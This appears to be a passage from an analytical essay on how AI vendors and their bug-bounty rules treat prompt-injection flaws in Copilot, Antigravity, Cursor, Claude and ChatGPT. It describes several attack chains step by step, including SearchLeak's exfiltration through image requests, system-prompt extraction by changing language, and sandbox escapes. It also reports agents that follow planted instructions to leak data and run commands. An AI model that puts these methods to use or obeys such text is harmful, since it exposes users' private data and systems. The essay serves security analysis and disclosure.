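Microsoft responded differently when an outsider could obtain a victim's data. In 2025 the research group Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* describes how an attacker could send an ordinary-looking email with a hidden prompt. When Copilot later read the email while helping the recipient, it would follow the prompt and send out sensitive company data. The data left in an image address, so the recipient did not have to click anything.

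Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how the security company combined three weaknesses in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot into an attack that began with a link. Microsoft tracks SearchLeak under the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2026-42824.

1. The attacker sends the victim a link to Copilot's search page, on a genuine Microsoft site. The link's address contains a prompt, which Copilot carries out as soon as the victim clicks.
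2. Copilot searches the victim's mailbox as the prompt directs. It begins an answer that contains the code for an image, with the subject line of an email in the image's address.
3. Microsoft's software turns such code into harmless text, but only after Copilot has finished writing. The browser displays the answer as it arrives and requests the image before then.
4. The page allows images only from approved sites. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is one of them, so the attacker's prompt has the browser ask Bing to look up an image stored on the attacker's server.
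5. Bing's own server requests that image, and the subject line appears in the attacker's log.

A subject line can contain a login code, and Varonis found that the method could also expose calendar entries and files in the company's shared storage. The leak required all three weaknesses. For example, if Microsoft had made the text harmless before the browser displayed it, the prompt would still have run, but this leak would have failed.

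SearchLeak also shows how the own-session argument can mislead a reviewer. Copilot did everything in the victim's session, with the victim's permissions, and the prompt arrived as though the victim had typed it. A reviewer who checked only which account made the request would have found a user searching their own email. To see the violation, the reviewer also has to check who wrote the prompt and who received the result.

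Varonis also discovered CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). Alger (2026) reported in *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* that it affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The attack used a malicious link and false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. After one click, it silently sent out data from the victim's connected apps, including Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, according to United Nations University.

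The table includes scores from CVSS, a standard scale for vulnerabilities that runs from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Attacker | Data at risk | Clicks | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who can email the victim | Company data the victim can open | None | Critical, CVSS 9.3 |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Anyone who can send the victim a link | The victim's work email, calendar and files | One | Critical, CVSS 6.5 |
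| CoSnitch, 2026 | Anyone who can send the victim a link | The victim's connected apps | One | CVSS 8.8 (high) |

The ratings are less consistent than the decisions to fix the flaws. Microsoft's AI criteria rate a one-click leak as Important, yet the company marked SearchLeak critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the same flaw a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium on that scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The criteria are only guidelines, and Microsoft may have given extra weight to the business data at risk. Whatever their ratings, all three attacks gave outsiders data they had no permission to read, which none of Russell's findings appears to have done.

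Microsoft was applying this distinction at the time of the January dispute. About a week after Russell's disclosure, it patched Reprompt, a one-click leak in the consumer Copilot that Varonis had reported in August 2025. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, December 5, 2026) reports three similar methods, together named ReLeak, that need no click.

### Whether small findings help later attacks

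A researcher can reply that attackers combine minor weaknesses into serious attacks, so a vendor should not wait for a complete attack before acting. Events after January give this argument some support.

Varonis found CoSnitch partly by questioning Copilot about itself. Copilot normally waits for the user to press Send before it acts on a prompt. The researchers asked whether a link could get around this, and kept asking why Copilot blocked certain actions until its answers revealed how to bypass its defenses. They did not need to reverse-engineer the software or obtain leaked code.

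Johann Rehberger has used the system prompt in a similar way. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he recounts asking Copilot for its system prompt in German after Microsoft had made it harder to obtain in English. Microsoft later blocked that too, and Copilot refused to list its tools. He got the tools' names by asking for them in XML, a structured text format. With a list of tools, an attacker can see what a successful injection could do.

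In a more serious example, Rubrik Zero Labs found a way past the checks on which code Copilot will run, then gained full control inside the sandbox. Neither step exposed another person's data, but the team then escaped from the sandbox to its host machine and from there reached a victim's Microsoft 365 data. The complete attack began with hidden text in a Word document. Microsoft paid $48,000 for the report and patched the flaw in June 2026, according to Forkast News.

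That same month PromptArmor reported a way around the sandbox restrictions in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks. An attacker could run commands that sent out Outlook email and SharePoint files, and clicking the stop button did not prevent this. Microsoft had mitigated the flaw by August 19. The sandbox in a product like this is connected to private data, so a command run inside it can do far more than one run in an empty environment.

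Still, not every early step in an attack is a vulnerability. Almost any fact about a product can help an attacker, including facts in its manual. Under its Windows severity criteria, Microsoft sensibly rates a vulnerability by the worse result if an attacker can combine it with by-design behavior to do more harm. A researcher who demonstrates the whole attack gets credit for its full effect, but the by-design behavior does not become a flaw by itself.

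The rule's drawback is that researchers are rewarded only for a complete attack, and by the time they have one, a criminal may have one too. Microsoft can address the early steps without paying for every report of one. Rehberger's experience suggests that it already tries to keep system prompts hidden while refusing to call their disclosure a vulnerability. That position is consistent, because a company can try to make an attack harder without promising that the obstacle will hold.

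### When an injection only falsifies the output

Microsoft's test is clear when private data reaches an outsider or when users' experiments affect only themselves. It is less clear when an outsider's text changes what a user sees but no data leaks.

Suppose Dana asks Copilot to compare quotes from two suppliers. If hidden text in the first supplier's document makes Copilot misstate that supplier's own price, the supplier has gained little, since it could have written a false price in the quote. But the hidden text might instead make Copilot overstate the second supplier's price. The first supplier cannot edit its competitor's quote, so Copilot has given it a new way to influence what Dana reads.

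The second case is a security problem if judged by what the attacker gains. Under Microsoft's criteria, it looks like influence on the output, which has no severity rating. It does not fit the separate content categories well either. The nearest one, information integrity, covers false material intended to deceive or manipulate "public understanding", and Dana's comparison is private. The result therefore depends on whether Microsoft commits to protecting a summary from people whose documents contributed to it, and its published criteria contain no such commitment.

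The case is stronger when Copilot writes the false figure into a file. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack in which hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft 365 Copilot alter a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished report, so they could affect the next document made from it. This meant the attacker could change files they could not open.

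Microsoft could classify this as a privileged action on behalf of another user, a category it rates Important or Critical. But the criteria do not define "privileged action", and a reviewer might see only a document with wrong numbers in it. Microsoft released two fixes, but neither fixed the underlying flaw. It evidently did not consider the behavior acceptable, even though no data had to leave the victim's account.

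### Links and memories

Under Microsoft's criteria, a flaw is at least Important if clicking a link sends another user's private data to the attacker in the link's address. In January 2024, Rehberger reported an attack on Copilot that leaked personal information. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* that the attack later stopped working and that Copilot no longer seemed to display links at all. Microsoft did not answer his question about how it had fixed the flaw.

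A fixed link to a fake login page is harder to classify. As with the similar link in Slack AI, the assistant makes the link more credible but gives the attacker no new access to data. Whether that is a security flaw depends on what the vendor promises about the links it displays. If the vendor says it shows only links it has checked, an attacker who gets an unchecked link displayed has defeated a security feature. Without that promise, the vendor can more plausibly call the link misleading output, although users may still trust it.

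False memories raise the same difficulty over stored data. CoSnitch was easy to classify because the attack stole information as well as planting false memories. If a link only planted a memory, Microsoft's table would not settle how to classify it. A reviewer could call it a privileged action, because an outsider has changed something in the victim's account, or influence on later output.

The first reading is better because, as with ChatGPT's memory, a stranger has no other way to edit the user's saved preferences. Microsoft itself treated promotional memories as a threat in February 2026, when it said that it had added protections to Copilot and that several previously reported behaviors no longer worked. Microsoft could remove the doubt by stating in its criteria that only the user may authorize a change to memory. A memory planted by a stranger's link would then cross a boundary Microsoft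 had promised to enforce, and a reviewer would not need to wait for the memory to leak anything.

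## The argument that the user accepted the risk

Vendors of coding assistants have closed several reports by arguing that the user accepted the risk. The product displayed a warning, the user chose to trust a folder, connector or extension, and the vendor held the user responsible for what followed. This argument goes further than Microsoft's argument about Copilot, because a vendor can use it even when an outsider clearly gains something.

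The argument has three premises:

1. The user saw the warning and understood it.
2. The user could inspect what they were approving.
3. The approval covered the act that did the harm.

If all three premises are true, the user knowingly took a risk and the vendor may have nothing to fix. The premises are harder to defend for coding assistants because they run commands on a developer's own computer, often in folders of code that strangers wrote.

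### Trusting a folder

GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant inside Microsoft's code editor VS Code, adds the names of the files in the open folder to the prompt. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a file whose name contained an instruction for any AI assistant to open the file and follow the instructions inside. When the user typed a message, even "hello", Copilot Chat ran a script from the folder, and the script sent the contents of another file to an outside server.

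The attack did not work every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. Tenable argued that developers often approve actions quickly, and that running a setup script is normal in a new project.

Tenable submitted the report to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, in August 2025. On October 3 Microsoft replied that the behavior was not a security vulnerability and matched the design of Workspace Trust, the VS Code feature that asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors. Tenable reproduced the attack again on October 20, and Microsoft passed the details to its engineers. According to Tenable's advisory, there will be no fix.

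Microsoft explained its reasoning more fully in November, when it closed a report on forged approval prompts in the same assistant. In its reply, included in Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, Microsoft said that the attack needed several unusual user actions, did not work reliably and triggered warnings. It added that Workspace Trust assumes people review the code they choose to run.

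Google at first gave a similar answer about Antigravity, its coding tool based on VS Code. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) shows how a project could plant a lasting backdoor in the tool.

1. The attacker adds a file of rules for the assistant to a project. Antigravity's system prompt tells the model to follow such rules without exception.
2. The user opens the project, trusts it and sends any message.
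3. Following the rules, the assistant copies a configuration file from the project into a folder that Antigravity uses for every project.
4. Antigravity runs the commands in that file whenever it starts, even with no project open.

The backdoor remained after the user removed and reinstalled Antigravity, and the attack worked under the strictest settings.

Mindgard reported the flaw on November 19, 2025, the day after Antigravity's release. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but explained in its message that it already knew about the issue, and linked to a page of known issues. One entry covered running commands through prompt injection, but only if the user let the assistant run terminal commands automatically. Google asked researchers to report attacks that worked with that setting off. Mindgard's attack did, so its report was the kind Google had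 asked for.

Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On November 25 Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened a separate entry on data theft to cover "multiple vectors", and published its findings. Google then said it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether to fix it. Google initially considered the flaw not severe enough for a reward. Mindgard's account, last updated on December 8, records no fix.

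Mindgard also argued that this was not prompt injection, since Antigravity is supposed to obey a project's rules. But the term fits because the attacker, not the user, wrote those rules. Mindgard's better argument was that neither known issue mentioned changes to the settings for all projects. Johann Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published that month on Embrace The Red, described another way to run commands. According to Mindgard, his attack did depend on commands running automatically, so Google could more fairly call it known.

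### Trusting a connector or an extension

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in assistant. Developers can give the assistant data and tools from other services by connecting it to programs called MCP servers, which use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* tested the coding assistant Cursor with a connection to Jira, which companies use to track software problems as tickets. Many companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets, so a stranger can put text in front of the assistant by emailing support. Cursor refused when Zenity's ticket openly asked for API keys. When the ticket described the keys by a harmless name, Cursor found a login token in the project and could send it to an outside server as part of a web address. Cursor was in auto-run mode, in which it acts without asking each time. Zenity Labs says this configuration is common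 because approving every action is exhausting.

On June 30, 2025, three days after the report, Cursor replied that this was a "known issue". It said MCP servers connected to untrusted data posed a serious risk, and advised users to review each server and install only those that access trusted content. It also suggested listing sensitive files for the assistant to ignore. Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, considered it very difficult to keep untrusted content away from the model, because an attacker has so many ways to get text to it. In this case, the developer would have to check every customer's email or give up the Jira connection.

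Cursor made a similar argument in February 2026 but then abandoned it. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that let injected text from a connector or a web search write files outside the project and disable Cursor's sandbox. Cursor rejected the reports after four days because its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent, did not cover misuse of MCP servers. Ravia's team appealed to Cursor's security staff, who reopened both reports, and Cursor fixed the flaws in version 3.0. Although the connector delivered the attacker's text, the failure was in the sandbox, which Cursor had built so that commands could run without approval.

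Anthropic has not changed its answer on Claude Desktop extensions in the same way. These extensions are packaged MCP servers that run without a sandbox and with the user's full permissions. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who has connected Google Calendar and a tool that runs commands. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contains instructions to download and run code, and Claude does so.

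Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying it "falls outside our current threat model" (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). A spokesperson added that the user must have intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic told CSO Online (2026) that the security boundary depended on the user's configuration and the computer's existing controls.

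LayerX wrote that its attack required no confirmation prompt. Anthropic said the user had turned the prompts off. Both statements may accurately describe the same test, but the user's consent is relevant only if Claude Desktop would otherwise have asked before running the command.

The table compares what the user could do at the moment of agreeing.

| Dispute | What the user agreed to | Could they inspect the harmful text then? | Could they refuse and still use the assistant? |
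|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Trusting the folder | Yes, it was a file name | No |
| Antigravity | Trusting the folder | Yes, it was in the project's rules | No |
| Cursor and Jira | Installing the connector and turning on auto-run | No, the ticket came later | Yes, without Jira |
| Claude Desktop | Installing two tools and allowing them to run without prompts | No, the event came later | Yes, without those tools |

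Users could inspect a folder before trusting it, but they would lose the assistant if they refused. The Stack notes that Workspace Trust disables Copilot's chat in an untrusted folder, and Mindgard found that Antigravity's chat never got past a loading message. Users could more easily do without a connector, but they couldn't inspect what it would bring in later.

### Whether people read the prompts

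The best evidence against the first premise comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone might mean that almost all requests are harmless, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

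The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers would. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

Some dialogs also leave out what the user most needs to know. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared four command-line coding tools, all of which can start a project's own MCP servers as soon as the user trusts the folder. Google's Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, and Cursor's tool warns about them without listing them. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI show only a general question about trust.

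Earlier versions of Claude Code warned about a folder's MCP servers and let the user trust the folder without starting them. Anthropic removed both the warning and the option in version 2.1. The new dialog describes what Claude can do with files "here", although an MCP server can read any file the user can. Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report on the grounds that trusting a folder means consenting to its entire configuration. It had earlier fixed a flaw that let such servers start before the dialog appeared. The two decisions are consistent, since an attack that runs before the dialog appears bypasses consent, but they make the dialog's wording more important.

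### A trusted project that changes later

Suppose a developer understands the warning, inspects everything in a project, and trusts it. Two months later, someone else working on the project adds a malicious file. The developer could not have approved that file, because it did not exist during the review.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked the user to approve each MCP server in a project once, and then stored only the server's name. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command whenever the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again.

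Cursor released an update 13 days after these researchers' report, rather than telling them that the user had accepted the risk. Charikov and colleagues found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt.

The same remedy would not work for every file. Developers in a busy project change files many times a day, and a prompt for each change would soon get the reflexive approval that Anthropic measured. It makes more sense to ask again only about files that can start a program or instruct the assistant. Tickets and calendar events change constantly too, so a user's decision to trust Jira or Google Calendar is little evidence that the next message there is safe.

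### A prompt that hides what it approves

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes an attack that uses a symbolic link, which is a file name that leads to another file. A project contains what looks like a settings file but is a link to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that allow login to the machine. When the developer asks the assistant to set up the project, the assistant requests permission to edit the settings file. The developer agrees, and the edit adds the attacker's key to the list.

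Wiz found variations of this flaw in six coding assistants. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed it. In Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the real target, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" in February 2026 because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

This is a weak answer because the second premise is false. The developer could read the whole prompt without learning which file would change. Checking the file beforehand would have revealed the link, but the prompt is supposed to show the user what the assistant is about to do.

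Current versions of Claude Code warn the user. Anthropic told Wiz that it had released the warning on February 5, nine days before the report, after an internal review. That was in version 2.1.32, but Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, so the original warning may not have covered this attack. If Anthropic's dates are right, publicity did not prompt the change, and the company had already decided that users needed this information when it told Wiz that the user's approval was enough.

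In Windsurf, another of the six tools, the assistant changed the file before the user saw the Accept and Reject buttons. Notion similarly saved an edit before the user could approve it. Because the Windsurf prompt came after the change, it could not have served as consent, however it was worded.

### A victim who must click

A click shows that the victim took part in an attack, but not that they agreed to the result. In the Slack AI leak, for instance, the developer did not know that the link contained a key.

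The Hacker News (2026) describes a similar case called Claudy Day, in which an attacker placed a Google ad linking to a genuine claude.com address. That address forwarded the visitor to Claude with hidden instructions in the link. After the visitor clicked once, the attacker could take over the chat session and extract sensitive data. A cautious person who checked the address would have seen the vendor's own site.

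The vendor's argument is stronger when the user sees what will happen and must then approve it. A link can prompt Cursor to install an MCP server, but Proofpoint found that the victim had to click the link and then accept an installation prompt. It observed no way to install the server without that prompt in the default settings. A developer who accepts at least knows that Cursor is about to install something.

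The prompt protects the developer less if the attacker misleads them about why it has appeared. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* shows how an attacker can disguise an installation link as a routine request to review code. Microsoft's severity criteria sensibly rate a leak that needs a click as less severe, but still count it as a vulnerability.

### What no patch can fix

Users are responsible for some of the risk. A developer who downloads a stranger's project and runs its setup script gives that stranger control of the computer, with or without an AI assistant, and no change to the editor can make an untrusted project safe. If an assistant shows the exact command and waits for approval, the attacker gains little beyond the assistant's help in persuading the user to run it. This is the strongest defense of Microsoft's decision to reject Tenable's report, because some of the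 steps needed approval.

Anthropic can also point to what the user installed. Geordie AI notes that Claude Desktop cannot run code by default. A person who adds a tool for running commands presumably wants it to run them. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that autonomous agents are meant to chain actions together, so a vendor cannot simply fix this behavior. For example, a complete ban on passing calendar text to the command tool would stop Claude from running a weekly backup that the user had requested in a calendar reminder.

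Anthropic could change the extensions without making them useless, for example by having Claude ask the user one question before it runs the first command. Rock Lambros, who heads the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, which made it hard to present the danger as simply how agents work.

### When a documented risk is still a defect

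A vendor that calls something a "known issue" is saying that it already knows about the problem, which is a fair reason not to pay a second researcher for the same finding. That doesn't settle whether the product should work that way, and Willison noted that Google was working to fix the issues on its own list.

A documented risk is most clearly a defect when a protection fails to do what the vendor said it would. Antigravity had a setting that should have kept the assistant from writing outside the project, but Mindgard found that the setting had no effect on the attack. Zenity Labs turned on Cursor's protection for external files and found that the assistant could still read them. A user who accepts a general warning and relies on a protection has agreed only to the risk that would remain if the protection worked.

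The harm can also exceed what the user was warned about. Google's trust dialog warned that the assistant might take unsafe actions leading to "data exfiltration or data loss", and PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a disclaimer as Google's approach to the risk of data theft. A user might accept that risk for one project, but this is hard to read as permission for commands that run whenever Antigravity starts, even after a reinstall.

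The argument that the user consented is also weaker when an easy fix would leave the product just as useful. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes almost the same attack as the one on Copilot Chat, and Windsurf's developers also pointed to Workspace Trust. But Windsurf's assistant could open a web page without further approval, and the attack used this to send out information about the user and the project. Tenable suggested requiring approval for just the tool that opens web pages. Windsurf had released no fix when Tenable published its advisory in October 2025.

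Anthropic has since limited how much a blanket approval covers. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, and an automated check reviews each action instead. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A user's approval of a tool would then no longer cover every command that a stranger's text might trigger.

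Claude Code can run without anyone present on automated build servers, which developers use to test proposed changes to a project, so there may be no user to give consent. Adversa AI found that the trust dialog never appears in this mode, but Claude Code still starts any MCP server named in the proposed change, which can then read the passwords and keys available to the build. Anthropic could reasonably hold the person who configured the build server responsible for some of this risk, but nobody approved the attacker's MCP server.

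## What bug bounty rules now accept

Reviewers are supposed to judge reports by the vendor's published rules, and OpenAI and Google have rewritten theirs since the Slack and ChatGPT disputes of 2024. Both companies now offer bounties for third-party prompt injections that leak a victim's data, and still exclude jailbreaks. Their rules differ on attacks that work only some of the time, and probably on false memories that leak no data.

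### OpenAI's safety bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty program, the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for abuse and safety risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". One category is third-party prompt injection. A report in that category has to show that:

- an attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's browser;
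- the agent then performs a harmful action or leaks the user's sensitive information;
- the behavior can be reproduced at least 50% of the time.

OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. The program covers Codex, connectors and other tools that act for the user or read data as the user, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The top reward at launch was $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible issue reported with clear steps for fixing it.

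Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. It handles some kinds of more dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons, through private campaigns that researchers apply to join.

OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Its 2023 rules excluded all model safety issues, partly because those issues lacked such steps, but the company now checks each report for them. Rehberger's May 2024 report on false memories could have met the remediation condition, since he recommended specific changes to the application.

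### What the choice of program still decides

OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the new reports together and may move a report from one program to the other. A researcher who submits a report to the wrong program should no longer have it rejected for that reason alone. But the amount OpenAI pays still depends partly on whether it classifies the report as a safety issue or a security vulnerability.

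Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Unless OpenAI has also raised the safety maximum since March, a researcher whose report is reclassified from security to safety could lose at least three quarters of the possible reward. Researchers will therefore have good reason to contest the safety label even when OpenAI agrees to fix the flaw.

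The label can also decide whether the flaw enters the public record. OpenAI can issue CVE identifiers, which are public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Its policy of November 20, 2025 covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, but excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). A false memory compromises the integrity of a user's data, so the policy seems to cover it, but a reviewer could also call it model behavior and exclude it.

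OpenAI generally issues CVE numbers only for software it distributes, not for flaws on its servers, so even a flaw it accepts as a security vulnerability may not get one. The 2024 leak through the Mac application would plausibly qualify because users had the faulty program on their own computers, but a flaw in how OpenAI's servers save memories probably would not. A missing CVE number is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI rejected a report.

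### Google's rules for features that attackers can abuse

Google (2023) published its first reward criteria for AI products on October 26, 2023, following commitments it made at the White House that July. It put them in its program for abuse risks, in which someone can cause unexpected damage by using a product feature in an unexpected way. According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, these risks are "often inherent to product features", so the company should often keep the feature and add protections.

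Google's example is an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends also use it. The feature works as intended, but if the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use the feature to build a large database of users. Limiting lookups solves the problem without removing the feature.

Under this approach, a reviewer cannot reject a report solely because it describes "intended behavior", which was Slack's answer to PromptArmor. The reviewer also has to check whether a protection is missing.

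Under these rules, Google accepted a prompt injection in an AI product if victims could not see it and it changed their account or any of their assets. Google also accepted an injection if it affected a tool whose response "is used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". It excluded jailbreaks and false answers in the researcher's own session, as well as harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible.

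The second kind may cover a case that Microsoft's criteria leave unclear. A supplier's hidden text makes Dana's assistant overstate a competitor's price. No data leaves her account, but she uses the answer to decide which machine to buy. A reviewer could still reject the report by reading "decisions" to mean only those that software makes automatically.

Google was also more precise than Microsoft about system prompts. It accepted a report of an extracted prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information, such as a password, and not just instructions about tone.

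### Google's AI program of October 2025

Google moved these AI issues into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that a single set of rules would clarify which issues were in scope. By then Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for AI-related reports.

An issue belongs in the program if interaction with a language model or other generative AI is "an integral part" of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google then sorts reports by what the attack does. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that:

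- change a victim's account or data;
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval;
- persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment;
- steal a model's parameters;
- use server features without authorization;
- cause a persistent denial of service.

Google also accepts reports of a narrow kind of phishing, in which the attacker places persistent HTML where other users will see it on a Google-branded site. The page must not carry a warning that the content is user-generated, and Google must find the attack convincing.

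The reward also depends on the product. Flagship products include the Gemini apps, AI features in Google Search and the core Workspace applications. Standard products include AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, and the coding agent Jules. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. The maximum for leaks of sensitive data is $15,000 in both categories. Bonuses can bring the highest reward to $30,000.

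Google thus offers more for changing a victim's data in a flagship product than for leaking it. OpenAI seemed to have different priorities in 2024, when it fixed the leak of ChatGPT conversations but did not stop documents from writing false memories. Google may offer more for changing data partly because an AI agent acting on an account can do things such as delete files or unlock a door. Still, its reward table is hard to reconcile with the view that an attack matters only if it leaks data.

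Google also made it less important to researchers whether a report is classified as abuse or security, because one panel reviews all rewards and pays the highest amount available in either category. OpenAI runs two programs with different maximums, so researchers who report to it have more to lose from the classification.

### Why Google sends content problems elsewhere

Google asks people to report harmful or inaccurate output through each product's feedback function. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google says it doesn't think a reward program is "the right format" for such issues, because the program exists to bring in security and abuse reports and reward them promptly. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the feedback function records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model.

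This is a sensible way to handle most offensive or false answers. A bounty would mean paying for many wordings of a single weakness, which is also OpenAI's argument for its safety label. Engineers would learn more from a large sample of ordinary failures, each recorded with the model version.

The metadata argument is weaker, because Google could ask for the same details on a bounty form. Metadata makes the feedback function useful, but that doesn't justify paying nothing for a report sent that way. A researcher who mistakenly reports a data leak as bad output may also never learn whether a security engineer saw it.

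### Whether Google excludes prompt injection

SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the scope of Google's AI program. Yet Google's examples of qualifying bugs include prompt injections, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. In one, an indirect injection causes Google Home to unlock a door. In another, an injection makes the assistant summarize a person's email and send the summary to the attacker.

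The two accounts are consistent if Google excludes injections that affect only what the model writes and rewards those that also have a security effect. SecurityWeek calls the excluded matters "content-related issues" and lists data theft among the accepted attacks. This reading also matches the older abuse rules, under which Google rejected jailbreaks in the researcher's own session but accepted injections that changed a victim's account.

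If hidden text in the supplier's quote makes Dana's assistant write its summary like a pirate, she can report that with the feedback button. If the text instead makes the assistant send the supplier her company's price limit, Google should treat that as a leak of sensitive data. Both attacks use prompt injection, so a reviewer cannot tell from the technique alone whether a report is in scope.

The short version of the rule is therefore risky. A contractor with a long queue who remembers only that "prompt injection is out of scope" would close both reports. The reviewer who closed Rehberger's report on Claude within an hour may have made this kind of mistake. Vendors could make it less likely by defining the exclusion by the injection's effect, for example "injections that change only the text of a reply".

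### Anthropic's requirements

Anthropic told Rehberger in October 2025 that data exfiltration flaws like the one he had found in Claude were in scope. On May 7, 2026, it closed its vulnerability disclosure program to new submissions and directed researchers to its bug bounty on HackerOne. Disclosure programs typically accept reports without promising payment. Anthropic said it would continue to triage the reports it already had.

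Under its bounty policy, Anthropic asks for "detailed reports with reproducible steps" and pays nothing for a report that is "not detailed enough to reproduce the issue". This requirement concerns how well the researcher describes the attack, while OpenAI's 50% rule concerns how often the attack works, so a report can easily meet one and fail the other. For example, Rehberger could write down exactly what his document for Claude contained, even though Claude sometimes treated it as suspicious and refused to act on it.

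### The Slack and ChatGPT attacks under the current rules

To show what the new rules would change, the table applies them to the 2024 attacks that PromptArmor and Rehberger reported. It assumes that a researcher found each attack today, with the same facts, in an OpenAI or Google assistant, because neither company would judge a flaw in Slack's product, and Slack has its own rules. The conditions for OpenAI are those it announced, and the conditions for Google are those described by SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine.

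| Condition | Slack AI: API key placed in a link | ChatGPT: false memory only | ChatGPT: memory that leaks later chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a third party's text hijacks an agent | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI: harmful action or leak | Yes, after a click | Depends on the memory | Yes |
| OpenAI: works at least 50% of the time | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Google: AI is integral to the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
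| Google: the effect is on the list | Yes, a data leak | Yes, changed data | Yes, both |
| Google: no approval from the user | Yes, unless the click counts | Required only for leaks | Yes |

The answers in the top row are uncertain because OpenAI's rules refer to agents, and in 2024 Slack AI only searched messages and answered questions, so a strict reviewer might not count it as an agent. But OpenAI includes tools that read data with the user's access, which is how Slack AI found the key, and a category limited to products that browse or click would exclude many serious leaks.

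A report of the API key leaking through the link would be strong under either set of rules. A Google reviewer would have to decide whether clicking the link counts as approving the leak. It should not, because the developer did not know the address contained a key. Under its older abuse rules, Google also reduced the reward when an attacker needed prior access, and it could reasonably do so here because the attacker needed a workspace account.

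PromptArmor's phishing test probably wouldn't qualify for a bounty from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI requires a leak or a harmful action, but the link in the test contained no private data, and showing a link is a weak example of harm. Google would pay for phishing only if the attacker had placed HTML on a Google site, and an ordinary link in an assistant's answer doesn't meet that condition.

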